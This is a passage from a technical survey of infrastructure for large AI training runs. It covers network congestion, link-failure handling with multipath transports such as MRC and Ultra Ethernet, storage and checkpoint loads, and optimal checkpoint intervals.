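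The latency difference has little effect on large messages. At 1.9 microseconds per step, it adds 0.06 milliseconds to the 16-member all-reduce, or 0.3%. It matters more for rings with many members and for exchanges of small messages.

InfiniBand switches can avoid many collisions through adaptive routing, which sends packets over less busy paths. Some Ethernet equipment can do the same, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends adaptive routing over ECMP for RoCE. Incast affects both networks, because neither can deliver data faster than the receiver's link can carry it. InfiniBand's flow control, which keeps queues from overflowing, can also delay unrelated traffic, because a full buffer blocks the packets waiting behind it.

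Raffi and colleagues found that InfiniBand does not prevent congestion. They ran several jobs at once on four shared supercomputers. On JUPITER, which uses InfiniBand, a 224-GPU job spread across distant parts of the network took about 15% longer on average than it did alone. Placing its hosts in groups of four under the same switch reduced the delay to 5%. On Leonardo, another InfiniBand system, a job on about 1,000 GPUs took up to 65% longer on average when the scheduler scattered it over more than ten sections of the network.

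Comparable jobs on Alps and LUMI, which use an Ethernet-based network called Slingshot, slowed down little or not at all. The four systems also differ in their GPUs and layout, so the comparison can't show which network technology is better, but it suggests that a well-designed Ethernet network can handle this traffic. Large operators are replacing conventional RoCE. OpenAI and Microsoft already use the multi-path transport that Araujo and colleagues tested, and Meta (2026) has published a specification for its own replacement, MetaRoCE.

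### Losses as a run grows

The Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters, on the 504-GPU cluster that Lablup describes. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 "TPS" when the run grew from 16 to 60 nodes. The report does not define TPS, but it must mean tokens per second per GPU, because at either rate for the whole cluster, training on 19.7 trillion tokens would have taken more than a century. The cluster therefore processed only 2.9 times as much text per second with 3.75 times as many GPUs.

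The engineers had been running FSDP across all 480 GPUs in the 60 nodes, but switched to hybrid sharding (HSDP), which divided the cluster into six replicas of ten nodes each. FSDP ran within each replica, and only gradients crossed between replicas. Throughput rose by 26.5% to 5,400, within 2% of the 16-node figure. A summary table in the same report gives the rise for this step as 4,800 to 5,400, so another software change may account for part of the gain.

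The *Solar Open Technical Report* attributes the original slowdown to the volume of gradient traffic between nodes. If the exchange used rings, volume is unlikely to be the main cause, because each GPU sends almost as much data in a ring of 128 (1.98 times the message size) as in a ring of 480 (2.00 times). Latency is a more plausible cause. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes the training software Upstage used, the latency of FSDP's exchanges grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, until the exchanges take longer than the computation they overlap with. A ring of 80 GPUs needs only about a sixth as many steps as one of 480, but each GPU must store 1/80 of the model instead of 1/480.

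*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, shows a smaller loss of efficiency for a model with 7 billion parameters. Going from 4 to 64 nodes made training 13.96 times as fast, or 87.3% of the ideal 16 times. At 8 nodes, training reached 98.8% of the ideal speedup. The developers attribute the decline to communication, although they used tree-shaped exchanges on more than 32 nodes. Both comparisons start with several nodes, so they leave out any slowdown the network already caused at the starting size.

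### Slowdowns that last

*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for temporary slowdowns on a shared production cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs by submitting small test jobs and inspecting 27 large jobs from July 2024.

| Jobs | Slowed | Causes | Mean duration of slowdown | Average delay in finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPUs in one node | 6 of 392 | busy host processor (4), slow GPU (2) | 10 minutes | 12% |
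| 8 GPUs across four nodes | 43 of 107 | network congestion (42), busy host processor (1) | 24 minutes (congestion) | 15% |
| 512 to 1,024 GPUs | 16 of 27 | network congestion (13), congestion and slow GPUs (3) | 72 minutes | 35% |

In one 1,024-GPU job, congestion reduced training speed by 80%. A GPU then overheated while the congestion continued, and the job fell to 10% of its normal speed.

The congestion arose largely because jobs shared links, so these rates may not apply to a cluster that runs one large job. Wu and colleagues mention that other companies had seen similar slowdowns even on single-user clusters, but give no figures.

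Several later papers repeat the numbers from *GREYHOUND*, which can make the numbers look like independent findings. Lablup cites the share of large jobs affected and the 35% delay. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites the 72 minutes as the average duration of congestion, although three of the 16 slowed jobs also had slow GPUs. Lablup repeatedly excluded some of its own nodes for being slow, but it could not measure how much they slowed training because it did not record how long each step took.

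*Guard* (2026), a study of slowdowns in production training, reports that repairing degraded communication paths reduced the time per step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds. The 3% slowdown from the degraded paths is much smaller than the delays in *GREYHOUND*, but it would add about two days to a 60-day run if nobody noticed it.

A fixed communication plan makes such faults worse because it keeps sending the same amount of data over the slow link. Ferrero and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs on two hosts and reduced the link capacity of one GPU by 50–88%. With fixed plans, the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link. Plans that accounted for the measured speeds were up to 7.1 times as fast. In simulations of full training jobs, adapting the plan made training up to 4.99 times as fast. However, the researchers tested the complete system on only eight real GPUs.

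## How can a network keep running when links fail?

A slow link delays a training run, but a broken link can end it. Patel and Nishball calculated how soon this would happen on a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one network link each. They assumed that a link lasts five years on average before it fails. Five years is 2,628,000 minutes, so the average time until one of the 100,000 links fails is

2,628,000 / 100,000 = 26.28 minutes.

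Having fewer links helps even if each one is less reliable. Some hosts connect two GPUs through one shared transceiver, which halves the number of links. If the shared transceivers last only four years on average, the first failure comes after 42 minutes.

Meta's records suggest that links stop jobs less often than the five-year assumption implies. Switches and cables interrupted the Llama 3 run 35 times in 54 days, or once per GPU every 69 years. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one interruption every six hours. Other operators report more trouble. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that link failures outnumbered GPU failures over ten months of 2025 on one cluster run by the company Infrawaves. Optical modules and NIC hardware caused the link failures, and technicians could often fix them by reseating a module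 or resetting the NIC's driver. Many of the failures were link flaps, about half of which ended within seconds. Whether a flap stops a job therefore depends on what the NICs and the software do in those seconds.

### Why one broken link could end a job

A GPU in a conventional cluster has one NIC, connected to one switch. If the cable or a transceiver fails, the GPU has no other path to GPUs in other hosts. On a RoCE network, the NIC then gets no acknowledgement for the packets it sent, so it resends them. After a set number of attempts, it marks the connection as failed. Until recently, NCCL had no way to move the transfer to another connection, so the collective hung. The other GPUs waited until the watchdog timeout expired, and the whole job restarted from a checkpoint.

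Operators also treat a whole server as down when one NIC or transceiver fails, because tensor parallelism makes the server's GPUs depend on one another. Patel and Nishball warned in 2024 that operators would have to treat whole racks of 72 GPUs the same way unless networks became more flexible.

A broken link between two switches should be less serious because other routes exist, but conventional switches have to recalculate their routes first. This can take seconds or even tens of seconds, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). Training stalls in the meantime, and jobs have often crashed. Some faults don't trigger a recalculation. Araujo and colleagues have seen switches that stopped forwarding packets while their links stayed up and their control software reported no problem. They cite a three-month study of 180,000 data-centre switches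 in which software bugs caused 17% of failures.

### Eight networks in place of one

In May 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), the multi-path transport that outperformed RoCE in the tests described earlier. OpenAI's announcement also lists Intel as a partner. MRC extends RoCE and runs in the NIC. The partners published the specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. OpenAI uses MRC on all its largest GB200 supercomputers, including one in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft uses it in its Fairwater supercomputers.

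Engineers can split an 800 Gb/s NIC port into eight ports of 100 Gb/s and connect each to a different switch. The switches form eight separate networks, called planes, and a packet stays in one plane from sender to receiver.

The switches can be split in the same way. A switch that forwards 51.2 terabits per second can have 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 ports at 100 Gb/s. In a two-tier network with full bandwidth, a bottom switch with k ports uses half of them for NICs and half for links to top switches. Each top switch also has k ports and connects once to every bottom switch, so there can be k bottom switches. The network therefore has room for

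k × k/2 = k²/2

Each plane can connect k × k/2 NIC ports, where k is the number of ports per switch. With k = 64, this is 2,048. With k = 512, it is 512 × 256 = 131,072, so eight times as many ports per switch makes the network 64 times as large. Every GPU has one port in each plane, so all eight planes connect the same 131,072 GPUs.

Each plane needs 512 bottom and 256 top switches, so eight planes need 6,144 switches. A three-tier network of 800 Gb/s ports needs 5,120 switches for half as many GPUs. The multi-plane network uses 60% as many switches per GPU, and its longest path crosses three switches instead of five.

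A failure also removes less capacity when there are more links. A bottom switch with 32 uplinks loses 3% of its uplink capacity when one fails, compared with 0.4% for a switch with 256. If a GPU's NIC has eight links instead of one, a broken link removes an eighth of the GPU's bandwidth instead of all of it.

The disadvantage is that there are more links to fail. Each GPU needs eight links from its NIC and another eight between the tiers, which makes about 2.1 million for the full network. If each failed once in five years, one would fail every 75 seconds on average. Real failures would come in clusters, because several links can share a transceiver, but they would still be too frequent for operators to stop a job each time.

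### Sending one transfer over hundreds of paths

Under conventional RoCE, a connection would use only one of the eight planes. MRC instead sends successive packets of the same transfer along different paths, a technique called packet spraying. When a connection opens, the NIC picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, split evenly across the planes, and rotates through them. Each packet carries a number, called the entropy value, that determines its path. Switches mark packets on busy paths, and the receiver reports the marks to the sender, which then avoids those paths for a while.

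Sprayed packets arrive out of order, so every MRC packet includes the memory address for its data. The receiving NIC can then write the data to the right place immediately. The NIC tracks which packets have arrived and reports the missing ones to the sender, which resends only those. Conventional RoCE resends the missing packet and everything after it.

*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design keeps this tracking manageable. The receiver limits how far ahead the sender may go, so it never has to track more packets than its NIC has memory for. MRC also supports only RDMA writes, the only operations OpenAI's training software needs.

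MRC turns off the pause signals of conventional RoCE, so a switch with a full queue has to discard data. With packet trimming, the switch removes the data from a packet but forwards the header at high priority. The receiver can then request the packet again without waiting for a timer to run out. Trimming is most useful during incast, when rerouting packets can't relieve congestion on the receiver's link.

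Trimming also helps the NIC distinguish congestion from failure. A trimmed packet is a sign of a full queue. If a packet disappears altogether, a link may be broken, so the NIC immediately replaces that path with a spare one in the same plane. Some packets disappear only because of random bit errors, so the NIC probes the retired path and uses it again if enough probes get through. Detecting and avoiding a failed path takes a few tens of microseconds.

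A broken NIC link takes longer to handle because many other NICs may still be sending data to the dead port. The affected NIC sends them a list of its working ports, and they stop using the plane that is down. On NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 NICs, moving all the connections typically takes a few seconds.

### Fixed routes

Switches normally choose the next link for each packet and recalculate their routes after a failure. Araujo and colleagues turned off the recalculation because it happened after MRC had already moved the traffic, and it upset the new balance. Very large switches also make conventional routing harder. Most top switches are likely to have at least one broken link, so a 512-port bottom switch would need a separate list of usable uplinks for nearly every other bottom switch.

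With source routing, the sending NIC chooses the whole route. MRC can do this with a standard called SRv6, which places a series of 16-bit switch identifiers in the packet's destination address. When a switch finds its own identifier at the front, it shifts the address by 16 bits to move the next one to the front. It then looks up the new address in a table to find the outgoing port. Operators fill in this table when they install the switch and generally don't change it afterward. If a route fails, the switches do nothing, and the sender uses a different route.

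Fixed routes also make faults easier to find. At OpenAI, a program on every host sends probes to nearby switches and back. Together, the hosts test every link each millisecond. If probes to a bottom switch return but probes to the top switch above it do not, the fault lies beyond the bottom switch. On a network that chooses paths by hashing, operators can't be sure which links a probe used.

### What happened when parts failed

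OpenAI's largest jobs had several flaps a minute on links between the tiers, with no measurable effect on training. Technicians now repair many links without first taking them out of service. When a job on 75,000 GPUs started without a list of broken links, each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute, and the NICs soon stopped using the bad paths.

Failures next to the NIC have a larger effect. During a pretraining job on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver on a bottom switch flapped and repeatedly cut one link to each of four hosts, three of which were in the job. The cluster had four planes of 200 Gb/s, so each affected NIC lost a quarter of its bandwidth. The whole job's throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered fully. The job did not crash, and the hosts stayed in it. It lost the equivalent of about 15 seconds of training, whereas a conventional restart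 can take ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs. On other occasions, the job slowed by much less than the share of bandwidth lost.

Four top switches needed a reboot during the 75,000-GPU job. In one case described by Araujo and colleagues, the switch stopped forwarding packets, which affected about a quarter of the connections and dropped about 580,000 packets. Throughput dipped briefly until the NICs switched to other paths. Monitoring software then rebooted the switch, which had no effect on the job. Previously, the operations team would have had to plan a reboot carefully to avoid disrupting training.

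Laboratory tests gave similar results. Researchers disabled 20 links between the tiers, one after another, with minimal effect on a transfer between two servers. Turning off four of a NIC's eight ports halved its speed, but the transfer continued.

The ring all-reduce test described earlier was part of a wider comparison of conventional RoCE and MRC on 64 AMD GPUs with 400 Gb/s NICs. RoCE ran on a single network with pause signals and DCQCN, while MRC ran on four 100 Gb/s planes. The researchers set the NICs to drop a fixed share of incoming packets at random. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

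| Test | Conventional RoCE | MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, large messages, 0.1% loss | poor | little affected |
| Ring all-reduce, 1% loss | practically unusable | about a third of the intended speed |
| All-to-all, no loss | extra connections did not help | faster at every message size |
| All-to-all, large messages, 0.1% loss | barely affected | less affected than RoCE |
| All-to-all, small messages, 0.1% loss | very poor | much less affected than RoCE |

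RoCE coped with some packet loss in large all-to-all exchanges because each GPU had many connections open, and while one connection recovered, the others kept sending. In a ring, each GPU sends to only one neighbour, so any pause delays the whole ring.

This test changed the transport, the routing and the number of planes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A smaller test on 16 servers used a single plane for both RoCE and MRC. When eight servers each sent data to a different partner, some RoCE connections got only a half or a third of the full 400 Gb/s, while every MRC connection reached about 390. Spraying therefore helps even without extra planes. In the incast test on the same servers, the unrelated connection lost about 25% of its speed under RoCE and none under MRC.

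### Limits of MRC and its evaluation

The companies that designed MRC, some of which sell hardware for it, also wrote the evaluation. They had no large cluster for comparing MRC directly with RoCE. In the only large-scale collective benchmark they report, 42,000 GPUs exchanged data with neighbours, a simple pattern that creates no incast, and reached 92 of a possible 100 GB per second. The comparison also left out InfiniBand and Ethernet switches with adaptive routing, both of which avoid many of the collisions that slowed RoCE. Araujo and colleagues describe individual failures in detail but do not report how often jobs stopped before and after the change, or how much effective training time increased.

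Some single points of failure remain. In the four-plane clusters, all four links of a NIC pass through one transceiver at the host. If it flaps, the NIC loses every port, its connections fail and the job stops. Araujo and colleagues call such events rare but give no rate. They suggest a different optical design might solve the problem. The laboratory test with half the ports turned off supports this, since a NIC whose ports were divided between two transceivers could keep running on one.

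A NIC link that loses many packets without going down is also difficult to handle. MRC can't reliably identify which end of the path is at fault, and it keeps the load on all planes equal, so the bad link slows the whole transfer. The monitoring software has to find the link and signal the NIC to avoid it.

How much time MRC saves depends on how many interruptions the network causes. In Meta's later job, switches and cables caused about 5% of interruptions, and communication timeouts of unclear origin made up another 9%. Eliminating all of these would leave about 86% of the interruptions, although some of the PCIe faults may also have come from NICs. Infrawaves would have more to gain, because link failures were its most common kind of interruption. MRC also prevents slowdowns from congestion, which these counts don't include.

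### Ultra Ethernet

Ultra Ethernet is a broader attempt to replace RoCE. AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began it in 2022, and its consortium had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 562-page first version of the specification. The specification introduced much of what MRC uses, including packet spraying that responds to congestion, immediate placement of out-of-order data and optional trimming. Several people who helped write it later worked on MRC.

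Ultra Ethernet defines a new protocol that also serves scientific computing and storage. It can send data without first setting up a connection, and its designers want it to support millions of endpoints. MRC keeps RoCE's connections and most of its programming interface. According to Sohan and colleagues, this makes MRC easier to adopt, because an entirely new standard needs new hardware, new software and years of testing to make different manufacturers' products work together. But MRC also needs new NICs, and they can't use it to communicate with NICs that support only conventional RoCE.

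The two also differ in how they select paths. An Ultra Ethernet sender changes the entropy value from packet to packet, and each switch hashes it to pick a link. The sender knows only that packets with the same value take the same path as long as nothing fails. Different values can also lead to the same path. In an example network with 16 paths between two endpoints, two randomly chosen values share a path 6.25% of the time. These collisions are brief because the values keep changing, and the switches' queues can absorb them. But operators can't easily trace a lost packet to a particular cable.

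Ultra Ethernet can still avoid bad paths. In one optional scheme, the sender reuses the entropy values that come back in acknowledgements. A broken path returns no acknowledgements, so the sender stops using that path's values.

MRC can also run on hashed paths. Source routing, trimming, path probes and multiple planes are optional in its specification, so a NIC can support MRC without some of the features behind OpenAI's results. There is less production evidence for Ultra Ethernet, and Hoefler and colleagues say the consortium tested its congestion management in simulation.

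### Repairing connections in software

Clusters without such NICs can handle some failures in the communication library, because a host with eight GPUs usually has eight or more NICs. Zhang and colleagues built VCCL, a library that gives each GPU a backup connection through the second-closest NIC in its host. If the NIC has two ports, the backup uses the second port instead. When a port goes down, VCCL first lets the hardware retry for about ten seconds, since many flaps end by themselves. The receiver then signals over the backup connection which piece of data it needs next, and the sender resumes from there. Once the port works again, traffic returns to the original connection.

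In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, a port failure made NCCL hang, while training with VCCL resumed after the timeout at almost its normal speed. Infrawaves then deployed VCCL's backup connections on a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. Moving some of the NICs to two planes had already reduced the GPU time lost to link failures by about 30%, and the reduction reached nearly 90% after the backup connections were added. These figures compare one cluster before and after the changes, so changes in the number of failures could explain part of the reduction.

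A GPU that switches to its neighbour's NIC has to share that NIC's bandwidth, so *R2CC* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distributes traffic among the remaining NICs according to their available bandwidth. With this method, network failures slowed training by less than 1.1%, but it was tested only on four servers with 32 GPUs in total and in simulations of up to 1,024 GPUs.

If a sender switches NICs in the middle of a transfer and the acknowledgement of its last write was lost, the sender can't determine whether that write arrived, and repeating it may carry out the same operation twice. *SHIFT* (2025) proves that no failover between NICs can guarantee that each operation happens exactly once if it treats the receiving NIC as a black box and avoids extra copies of the data. Training can accept a weaker guarantee, because writing the same gradients to the same address twice does no harm as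 long as the signal that they have arrived still comes in the right order.

NVIDIA has begun to add similar features to NCCL itself. *NCCL Release 2.30.3*, from April 2026, includes an optional setting for InfiniBand ports that lets a group of GPUs continue after a temporary network fault without setting up all its connections again.

Links that slow down without failing need a different approach. MCCL, the library by Ferrero and colleagues whose simulated gains were described earlier, measures the speed between GPUs during ordinary collectives and sends no test traffic. A controller smooths out short fluctuations in the measurements. If a slowdown persists, the controller computes a new communication plan, starting from the old one to save time. The GPUs then agree on which collective will be the last to use the old plan, and they switch together after it.

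In a test on eight GPUs in two hosts, halving the capacity of one link cut the speed of an all-gather from 74 to 45 GB per second. After 78 milliseconds, the GPUs started using the new plan, and the speed rose to 60 GB per second. For groups of 512 GPUs, computing a plan can take tens of seconds, which is still short compared with slowdowns that last an hour. The large simulated gains are less certain, because the simulations assumed prompt notice of each fault without testing whether the controller could detect it. MCCL adapts only all-gathers and all-to-alls, so it can improve only the second half of an all-reduce.

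MCCL could complement MRC. A slow PCIe link inside a host, like the one that delayed ByteDance's 128-machine job, slows data before it reaches the network, so MRC's spraying of data over more paths doesn't help. MCCL measures the whole route from GPU to GPU, including PCIe, and can send less data through the slow link.

All these methods assume that the machines at both ends of the link still work. If a GPU or host fails, a library can reconnect the remaining machines, but *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (2026) points out that the training software must also restore the model and optimizer state and repeat the interrupted work. Unless the library and the training software coordinate this recovery, a local failure can still force every machine to restart.

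## What does training demand of storage?

A training run uses storage in three ways. The hosts read training data throughout the run, often in many small pieces. At intervals, they all write a checkpoint at the same time. After an interruption, they all read the last checkpoint back. Training can't resume until the slowest host has finished, so the time lost when a fault stops a run depends partly on storage.

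These loads differ so much that MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, tests data reading and checkpointing as separate workloads. They also vary over time. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026) found the most file activity before training started, while the hosts were copying and preparing the data. It also found that reinforcement learning, which generates its training data in memory, hardly used storage.

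### Small reads of training data

Text takes up little space, so data volume is rarely a problem for language models. Each step of Zyphra's training run used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, at four bytes per token, and lasted 2.5 seconds. That is 64 MiB per step, or about 27 MB per second for the whole cluster, which one hard disk could supply if the data were stored in the order it is read.

They usually aren't, because training software picks documents at random from many files. A storage device can carry out only so many operations per second (IOPS), however small each one is. Anthony and colleagues calculate the number a run needs as

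σ × (bytes per step / page size) / step time.

A page is the 4 KiB block in which the operating system reads files. The scatter factor σ is 1 for contiguous reads, between 1 and 2 for well-packed data, and up to 8 for badly fragmented data. Zyphra's 64 MiB is 16,384 pages, so its run needed about 6,600σ operations per second. At σ = 8, that is about 52,000, which is below the 70,000 that the cluster's single storage node could handle.

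Small models demand more of storage than large ones because their steps are shorter. With 1.5-second steps and σ at 8, the same storage node would have been too slow. A shortage can go unnoticed at first because the loading software reads ahead while the job is starting. The first steps run at full speed, and the step time jumps when this reserve runs out. Adding more loading processes only postpones the jump. Zyphra instead packs upcoming samples into one file in the order the GPUs will use them, and prepares each file while the GPUs train on the previous one.

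The Swiss institutions that trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, ran into similar trouble on the Alps supercomputer, which they share with other researchers. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that their data filled 63 TB in about 2,800 files. Large files suit a parallel file system because it has to look up each file's metadata (its location and attributes) before reading it. Training speed still varied from run to run, mainly because unrelated jobs slowed the shared file system. The speed became much steadier after the engineers moved the datasets, and other files that hosts read in small pieces, to a 5 PB all-flash system. But storage problems returned when they trained a version with 8 billion parameters, which ran on fewer nodes but processed text faster and so read more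 data per second.

The operating system keeps recently read files in spare host memory, called the page cache. The NIO Bench tests found that most reads came from this cache within microseconds, while reads that had to go to shared storage took 10 to 100 times as long. In synchronous training, these rare slow reads matter more than the average read time.

### Large writes and reloads

A checkpoint consists mostly of optimizer state. Adam, a common optimizer, needs three four-byte numbers per parameter: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages computed from its gradients. At 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Llama 3 405B is 4.9 TB. Zyphra's model has 8.3 billion parameters, and its main optimizer, Muon, keeps only one running average. By Anthony and colleagues' formula, which adds a two-byte copy of the weights, its checkpoints are about 85 GB.

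Hosts write checkpoints in long sequences, so bandwidth matters more than IOPS, and hard disks are good enough. The Apertus team sent checkpoints to a 100 PB disk system, which kept the flash free for small reads. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at the speed measured on 4,096 GPUs. The hosts wrote in the background, but training still slowed slightly during the writes.

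When saving a checkpoint, Zyphra pauses training only while the GPUs copy their state to host memory. Each data-parallel process then writes its own share of the optimizer state to a separate file while training continues. Saving this way is more than ten times as fast as the simplest method, which first gathers everything on one machine.

Writing in parallel also strains the file system because it produces many files. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that writes hundreds of files per process, ranging from a few megabytes to several gigabytes. The file system must handle metadata for all of them, and processes compete for the same metadata servers. Grouping small pieces into larger writes was up to 3.9 times as fast as one existing checkpointing tool and 7.6 times as fast as another. Loading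 is less well developed. The tools read a process's files one at a time and finish restoring each before starting the next.

Caching checkpoints in memory can also speed up reloading. Zyphra lets the page cache use 1 TB of each host's 2 TB of memory, enough for several recent checkpoints. The operating system keeps the cache when the training program crashes, so the restarted program can load a checkpoint almost instantly. The cache is lost if the host reboots, and a replacement host starts with an empty one.

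Storage hardware can be very fast. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives the headline result of the September 2026 benchmark round as a checkpoint rate of 877 GiB per second. At that rate, Beam's 7.7 TB checkpoint would take about eight seconds. But clusters in daily use can fall far short of what their storage could deliver.

### Checkpoints on the 504-GPU cluster

Lablup recorded the storage traffic of its Korean cluster for 55 days, during which Upstage trained Solar Open on 60 of the 63 nodes. The shared file system reads at up to 700 GB/s and writes at up to 250 GB/s. Each node reaches it through a separate 200 Gb/s link.

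The cluster saved 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each. That size is consistent with the 102-billion-parameter model, at just under 13 bytes per parameter. Storage use rose from about 450 to 963 TB, mostly because of accumulating checkpoints. All 523 would take up about 680 TB, which is more than the increase of about 513 TB, so the operators must have deleted some data.

| | Saving | Loading at a restart |
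|---|---|---|
| Events measured | 406 | 20 |
| Average speed | 40.1 GB/s | 150.8 GB/s |
| Share of maximum bandwidth | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Average size of a request | 1,021 KB | 440 KB |
| Average time per request | 2,026 ms | 78 ms |
| Share of that time spent queueing | 93.1% | 57.0% |

To save a checkpoint, each node copies data from its GPUs to a buffer in host memory and then sends the file system a series of write requests of about 1 MB each. A request took two seconds on average, of which it spent 1.89 seconds in a queue before the node sent it and 0.14 seconds waiting for the file system to respond. The queues formed because so many nodes sent large requests at the same time. At least 50 nodes were writing at once in 88% of the saves, so a few slow nodes were not the cause. Small files and metadata were not the cause either, since metadata made up less than 1% of operations.

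After a restart, nodes took 33 minutes on average to load both the checkpoint and the training data, with a median of 31. Lablup measured this time from the start of the session.

A faster link to the storage would probably not help much. A 200 Gb/s link carries 25 GB per second, but each node received only about 2.5 GB per second while loading and sent less than 1 GB per second while saving. A 1 MB request takes about 0.04 milliseconds to cross the link, so doubling the link speed would save 0.02 milliseconds out of 2,026. Together, the 60 links can already carry about twice as much data as the file system can deliver. Lablup likewise concludes that upgrading to 400 Gb/s is unlikely to shorten restarts substantially.

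The measurements do not show where the queue forms. The nodes may limit how many requests they have open at once, or the connection software or the storage system may be slow to accept more. Lablup sampled traffic only every 30 seconds, but a typical save took an estimated 18 seconds. Writing 1,295 GB in 18 seconds requires 72 GB per second, so the actual speed during a save may have been closer to 29% of the maximum than to 16%.

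The loading time is harder to explain. Solar Open had six replicas, so a restart needs six copies of the checkpoint, or 7.8 TB, which would take 52 seconds to load at the average speed. At that speed, the nodes could have read about 300 TB in 33 minutes, and Lablup does not explain the difference. The nodes may have read the same data repeatedly, or the average may leave out periods when little was read. In all 20 loads, the speed dropped towards the end, apparently because a few processes were still restoring parts of the checkpoint while the rest waited.

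An earlier problem on the same cluster suggests that better-organised reads can save far more time than faster links. When the engineers first ran training on 60 nodes, initialisation took more than eight hours. The training software was supposed to read large files in order, but the storage system received small, scattered reads that overloaded its metadata service. Each node received 4 to 10 GiB per second, which looked normal, and tests on two to four nodes had shown no problem. Initialisation took less than eight minutes after the engineers divided the data files among the processes and changed how the storage system deletes files and reads ahead.

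### How often to save

Frequent saves take time from training, but with rare saves a run has more work to repeat after each failure. Suppose each save delays training by δ, the run saves once every T, and the MTBF is M. Saving takes a share δ/T of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work on average. With one failure every M, the share of time lost this way is T/(2M). The total is

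L(T) = δ/T + T/(2M).

The best interval is where the derivative, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero:

T = √(2δM).

At this interval, the two losses are equal and add up to √(2δ/M). The interval comes from the Young–Daly formula, which goes back to a 1974 paper by Young. The Apertus team used the formula to choose its interval of 250 steps.

For most of the Korean run, δ was 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval is therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes, but the run saved every 133.5 minutes. The next table compares the run's three phases, which used progressively longer training texts. The last column is calculated from the formula.

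| Length of texts (tokens) | Save time | Actual interval | Best interval | Loss at actual interval | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

Waiting three times too long between saves raised the lost time to only 1.67 times the minimum. For an interval k times the best one, the multiple is (k + 1/k)/2. In the first phase, the difference was 0.87 percentage points, which would add up to about 11 hours over the 1,294 hours of training that Lablup analysed.

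The 23 sessions that Lablup found had ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, fairly close to the 1.1 hours the formula predicts for the usual interval. Some lost very little because an operator had stopped them shortly after a save. The 56.2-hour MTBF counts such stops as failures, which helps explain why it is shorter than the 78 hours between recorded faults on the same cluster.

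The save time is less certain. Lablup estimated how long the writes lasted, but the formula uses how long each save delays training, which is shorter if the GPUs keep working during the write. If a save delayed training by only five seconds, the best interval would be 24 minutes.

### Epoch AI's argument that failures won't limit scaling

A larger cluster fails more often, so it has to save more often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* (2024) uses the same formula to estimate how large a cluster could become before failures used up all its time. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, writes the loss as

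L(t) = c/t + gλt/2,

where c is the save time, t the interval, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate per GPU. The MTBF of the cluster is 1/(gλ), so this is the formula derived above in different letters.

Epoch AI takes its numbers from the Llama 3 run. It sets λ at one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours by dividing the run's GPU-hours by all 419 unexpected interruptions. The rate includes faults in hosts, the network and software, though Epoch AI calls it a GPU failure rate. Writing 4.86 TB to storage at 2 TB per second takes 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss is 2.1%.

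It then calculates the cluster size at which one failure would occur, on average, in the time it takes to save a checkpoint. If each save takes 2.5 seconds, that size is 50,000 hours divided by 2.5 seconds, or about 70 million GPUs.

Keeping checkpoint copies in GPU memory raises the limit. Suppose each GPU sends its 4 GB of checkpoint data to four other GPUs over a link that carries 50 GB per second. The transfer takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million GPUs. The run loses data only if every machine that holds a copy of the same part of the checkpoint fails within one step. With four copies, this is extremely unlikely if the machines fail independently.

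Both figures are points of collapse, and a cluster would become inefficient at much smaller sizes. At the best checkpoint interval, the loss is √(2cgλ), which reaches 10% at about 370,000 GPUs with storage checkpoints and at 2.8 million with copies in GPU memory. Epoch AI also assumes the storage delivers its full 2 TB per second. If it delivered only 16% of that, as in Lablup's measurements, and training paused for the whole write, the loss would reach 10% at about 60,000 GPUs.

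Developers with millions of GPUs would train a larger model than Llama 3 405B, so Epoch AI also estimates the limit for a model that grows with the cluster, using the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. If total network bandwidth grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs, Epoch AI puts the limit at 94 billion GPUs. This figure is wrong because the calculation uses the cluster's operations per second instead of the total operations in the training run. The same equation implies that Meta's 16,384 GPUs would have trained a model with about 260 million parameters, not 405 billion. Corrected for a 60-day run, the limit is about 41 million GPUs. If bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the limit remains far beyond any conceivable cluster.

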